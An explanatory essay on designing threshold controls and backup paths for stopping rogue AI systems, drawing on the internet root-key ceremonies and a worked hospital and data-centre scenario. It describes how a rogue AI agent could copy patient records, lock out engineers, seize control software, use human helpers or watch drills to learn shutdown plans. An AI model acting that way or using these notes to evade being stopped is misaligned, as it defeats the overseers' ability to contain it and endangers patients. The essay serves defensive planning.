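What happens when too few people sign depends on what the signatures authorize. If three of five people must sign, any three can block the action by refusing. Their refusal stops the chips if three signatures are needed to keep them running, as they might be under Petrie's licensing scheme, and leaves the chips running if three are needed to stop them.

| Default | Three holders are unreachable | Three holders are hostile |
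|---|---|---|
| Chips stop unless three sign | Everyone's chips stop when their licences expire | They can license a rogue AI's chips and refuse everyone else's |
| Chips run unless three sign to stop them | A rogue AI's chips keep running | They can stop everyone else's chips and leave the rogue AI's alone |

Three hostile holders have full control under either default. The default matters more when holders are absent or disagree. It should depend on whether a mistaken shutdown or a mistaken delay would do more harm.

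Raising the threshold lets fewer signers stop the chips by refusing. If four of five must sign to keep chips running, two can stop them, and if all five must sign, one can. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares a rule that all parties must approve a large training run to "distributing a veto". A veto may be acceptable for a new training run, which can usually wait, but it would be dangerous for a hospital's chips.

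*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals that would require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. If each of five governments had an independent 5% chance of refusing for selfish reasons, the chance of a stoppage would be 23% under a unanimity rule and 0.12% under a majority rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who would set a chip's rules, with options ranging from its owner to a group of states.

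The number of holders who must agree can vary with the action. Any two of five holders might be allowed to pause one AI system for 12 hours, while a longer or wider stop would need three or four. Two compromised holders could then order an unjustified pause, but it would affect only one system and last only 12 hours, provided they could not order another when it ended.

### The internet's root key

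The internet's name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, has used threshold control since 2010. Digital signatures let a computer check that the system's answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures leads back to one root key. IANA, part of the nonprofit ICANN, keeps that key in secure devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

Each site has seven officers, and three must take part before anyone can switch on a device and use the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars anyone affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, the company that signs the root records from day to day, from serving as an officer. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers from 13 countries. Seven other people hold shares of a secret that protects the backups. Any five of them can rebuild the secret, and each must prove once a year that they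 still have their share.

About four times a year, IANA holds a ceremony to sign the keys that Verisign will use in the next quarter. An administrator follows a published script while other staff open the safes and witnesses watch. IANA streams the event and publishes the logs and camera footage. It invites more than three officers in case some cannot travel, and a typical ceremony takes three to four hours (IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*).

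The system is working normally in late 2026. At the latest ceremony, on 12 November, officers in Virginia prepared signatures for the first quarter of 2027, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026). A new root key took over on 11 October, 21 months after IANA first published it. That delay gave verifiers time to add the new key, and ICANN found that more than 95% of those reporting their status had done so. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key.

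Two emergencies in 2020 tested the arrangement. On 11 February, a lock failed on a safe in California. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) reports that a locksmith spent about 20 hours drilling the safe open and that the ceremony took place four days late. The ceremony could go ahead only because three officers were able to stay, as one of them explains in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020).

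Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling to the April ceremony. If seven people each had an independent 10% chance of being absent, the chance of fewer than three attending would be only 0.02%, but the pandemic affected them all. Without new signatures, checks on internet names would have begun to fail in July, according to the trade news site Domain Incite.

ICANN's board allowed four officers to send their credentials to ICANN staff in Los Angeles and take part by video. The staff therefore held more than enough credentials to use the key, a situation the rules exist to prevent. The officers and the public could watch the staff but could not physically stop them. The staff also signed nine months of material instead of three, as ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains.

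IANA plans for such exceptions. If officers cannot attend and time is short, its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the officers' deposit boxes while being filmed. Davies says the main aim is to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace a key that it knows someone has misused. Detection would help less in a takeover if the people who noticed could not respond. Both sites are also in the United States, so one government could seize them despite the officers' many nationalities.

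The officers approve keys but not individual changes to the root records. Threshold control could likewise protect a chip-licensing authority's main signing key, but not the list of approved chips that the authority's software checks.

### What the other safeguards cost

An authority can set verifiers to fail open for some functions and closed for others. During an outage, a medicine cabinet should probably open for a nurse it recognises, because a delay could kill a patient. A request to create a new administrator can usually wait. But staff have to classify every function, and anyone who can cause an outage gains access to whatever fails open.

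As with chip licences, short-lived permissions cut off an AI sooner but leave a hospital less able to survive an outage. In 2020, the root key's operators partly avoided this trade-off by storing the extra signatures and releasing them three months at a time, so most would not yet be in use if something went wrong. A hospital could similarly keep a sealed reserve of short-lived permissions, although anyone who stole it would have access for longer.

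Giving hospitals, banks and power companies separate authorities would limit what an adversary gained by capturing one authority, but it would also slow containment. If ten authorities each had to revoke a rogue AI's credentials, and each had an independent 5% chance of failing to do so, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one credential still worked.

Emergency accounts let engineers log in when the main service is down or under hostile control. They must use a separate account database. A company might keep the passwords in sealed envelopes and sound an alarm whenever someone logs in with one. However, each account gives an intruder another way in, and an account that nobody tests may not work when people need it.

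Some independent ways to stop a system need no login, such as a power switch that technicians can reach by hand. An armed guard is another. In 1960 the American nuclear scientist Harold Agnew saw German planes carrying American bombs, guarded by a young American soldier. According to the National Security Archive (2014), Agnew told the soldier to shoot at the bombs if the pilots tried to take off without permission.

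At least one independent path should have no AI administrators. American law already applies a similar principle to nuclear weapons. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, the law requires that AI not undermine the authentication of orders and that carrying out a president's decision require "positive human action".

An independent path also gives an adversary another target. Suppose a data centre adds a power switch that two technicians must operate together, and each technician is as likely to be compromised or absent as each of the five key holders. If the two paths fail independently, adding the switch lowers the risk that no path works from 0.86% to 0.16%, but raises the risk that someone seizes at least one path from 0.12% to 0.37%. If one technician could operate the switch alone, the risk of seizure would be 5.1%.

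People whom an authority locks out by mistake need a way to appeal without logging in. If an emergency order disabled 10,000 accounts and 2% were mistakes, 200 people would need help. If each appeal took 20 minutes, eight clerks could handle them all in a little over eight hours. A rogue AI could also send a human helper to appeal, so clerks should issue only limited credentials, enough to treat a patient or buy food but not to administer a server.

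Rehearsals can show whether these arrangements work. The US military tests how likely nuclear crews are to receive a valid order and carry out every step, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). If a stop order has six steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the whole order succeeds only 74% of the time. Raising each step to 99% would raise the total to 94%. Drills take staff time. An AI that can watch them may also learn how people plan to stop it, so some details should stay on paper.

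### A hospital and its data centre

Suppose a hospital relies on a data centre a few miles away for its patient records and for an AI system that reads scans. Another AI agent manages staff accounts. The hospital and the data centre have separate authentication authorities, with different administrators and databases. The hospital sets these rules:

| Function | When the login service does not answer | How long a permission lasts |
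|---|---|---|
| Leaving a ward | The door opens from inside | No permission needed |
| Opening a ward door or medicine cabinet | It opens for staff on a stored list | 24 hours |
| Reading patient records | Staff can read a copy kept at the hospital | 24 hours |
| Reading scans with AI | The AI stops and radiologists take over | 1 hour |
| Creating an administrator | The system refuses | 15 minutes |

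Five people share the authority to stop an AI system: the hospital's medical director, a regional health official, the director of a neighbouring hospital, the data centre's duty manager and an officer of the doctors' professional body. Any two can pause a system for 12 hours, but a longer pause takes three and shutting down the whole data centre takes four. The AI servers have their own power switch, which takes two technicians to operate. Each site has two emergency accounts, and no AI administers those accounts or the switch.

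Suppose the account agent goes rogue at two in the morning, copying patient records and disabling the night engineer's login. A monitor alerts the data centre. If staff need ten minutes to understand the alert, half an hour to reach two holders by phone and five minutes to stop the agent's virtual machines, the agent loses access 45 minutes after the alert. If it has also taken over the data centre's control software, the technicians can use the power switch.

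Using the switch stops the scan reader too. If ten scans arrive each hour and the radiologists can read six, 48 of the 120 that arrive in 12 hours will have to wait. If 24 are urgent, the radiologists can read those first. But the design cannot recover records that the agent has already copied, or stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere. It also depends on the alert, which may come late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked for 11 days before the alert that led to their containment.

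A hostile administrator could try to lock 40 doctors out of a hospital's networked doors and cabinets, which would normally accept a new access list within seconds. To prevent this, the hospital could set them to accept no more than five removals an hour unless two of the five holders approve more. Removing 40 doctors would then take about eight hours, and the first doctors refused access could go to an appeal desk, where a clerk would check them against printed staff photographs and issue paper badges. The same rule would slow the response if an AI had stolen 40 accounts, because someone would have to reach two holders before all the accounts could be removed quickly.

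The limit would not protect four engineers, because the administrator could remove them all within an hour. The engineers would then need the appeal desk to get into the building and the emergency accounts to get into the computers.

A hostile health minister would be harder to resist. If the minister can dismiss the regional official and both hospital directors, three of the five holders depend on the minister. Replacing the neighbouring hospital's director with someone from a university outside the minister's control would reduce that to two. The minister could still get an AI system paused for 12 hours, but would have to persuade another holder to pause it for longer. A government willing to arrest the other holders could ignore the threshold.

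In an ordinary outage, a digger cuts the cable between the two sites, and the connection is down for fifteen and a half hours. Doors and cabinets use their stored lists, and doctors read the local records and write new notes on paper. The scan reader stops within an hour. If 40 temporary staff arrive who are not on the lists, two clerks, each taking three minutes per person, can give them all badges in an hour. If everyone had one-hour permissions, a shift of 400 people would need badges, and the last person would wait ten hours.

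If the repair took more than 24 hours, the medical director and one other holder could extend the stored permissions by a day from a console at the hospital. The extension would also let in anyone the hospital had dismissed since the cable broke, so the clerks would have to give the guards a list of their names.
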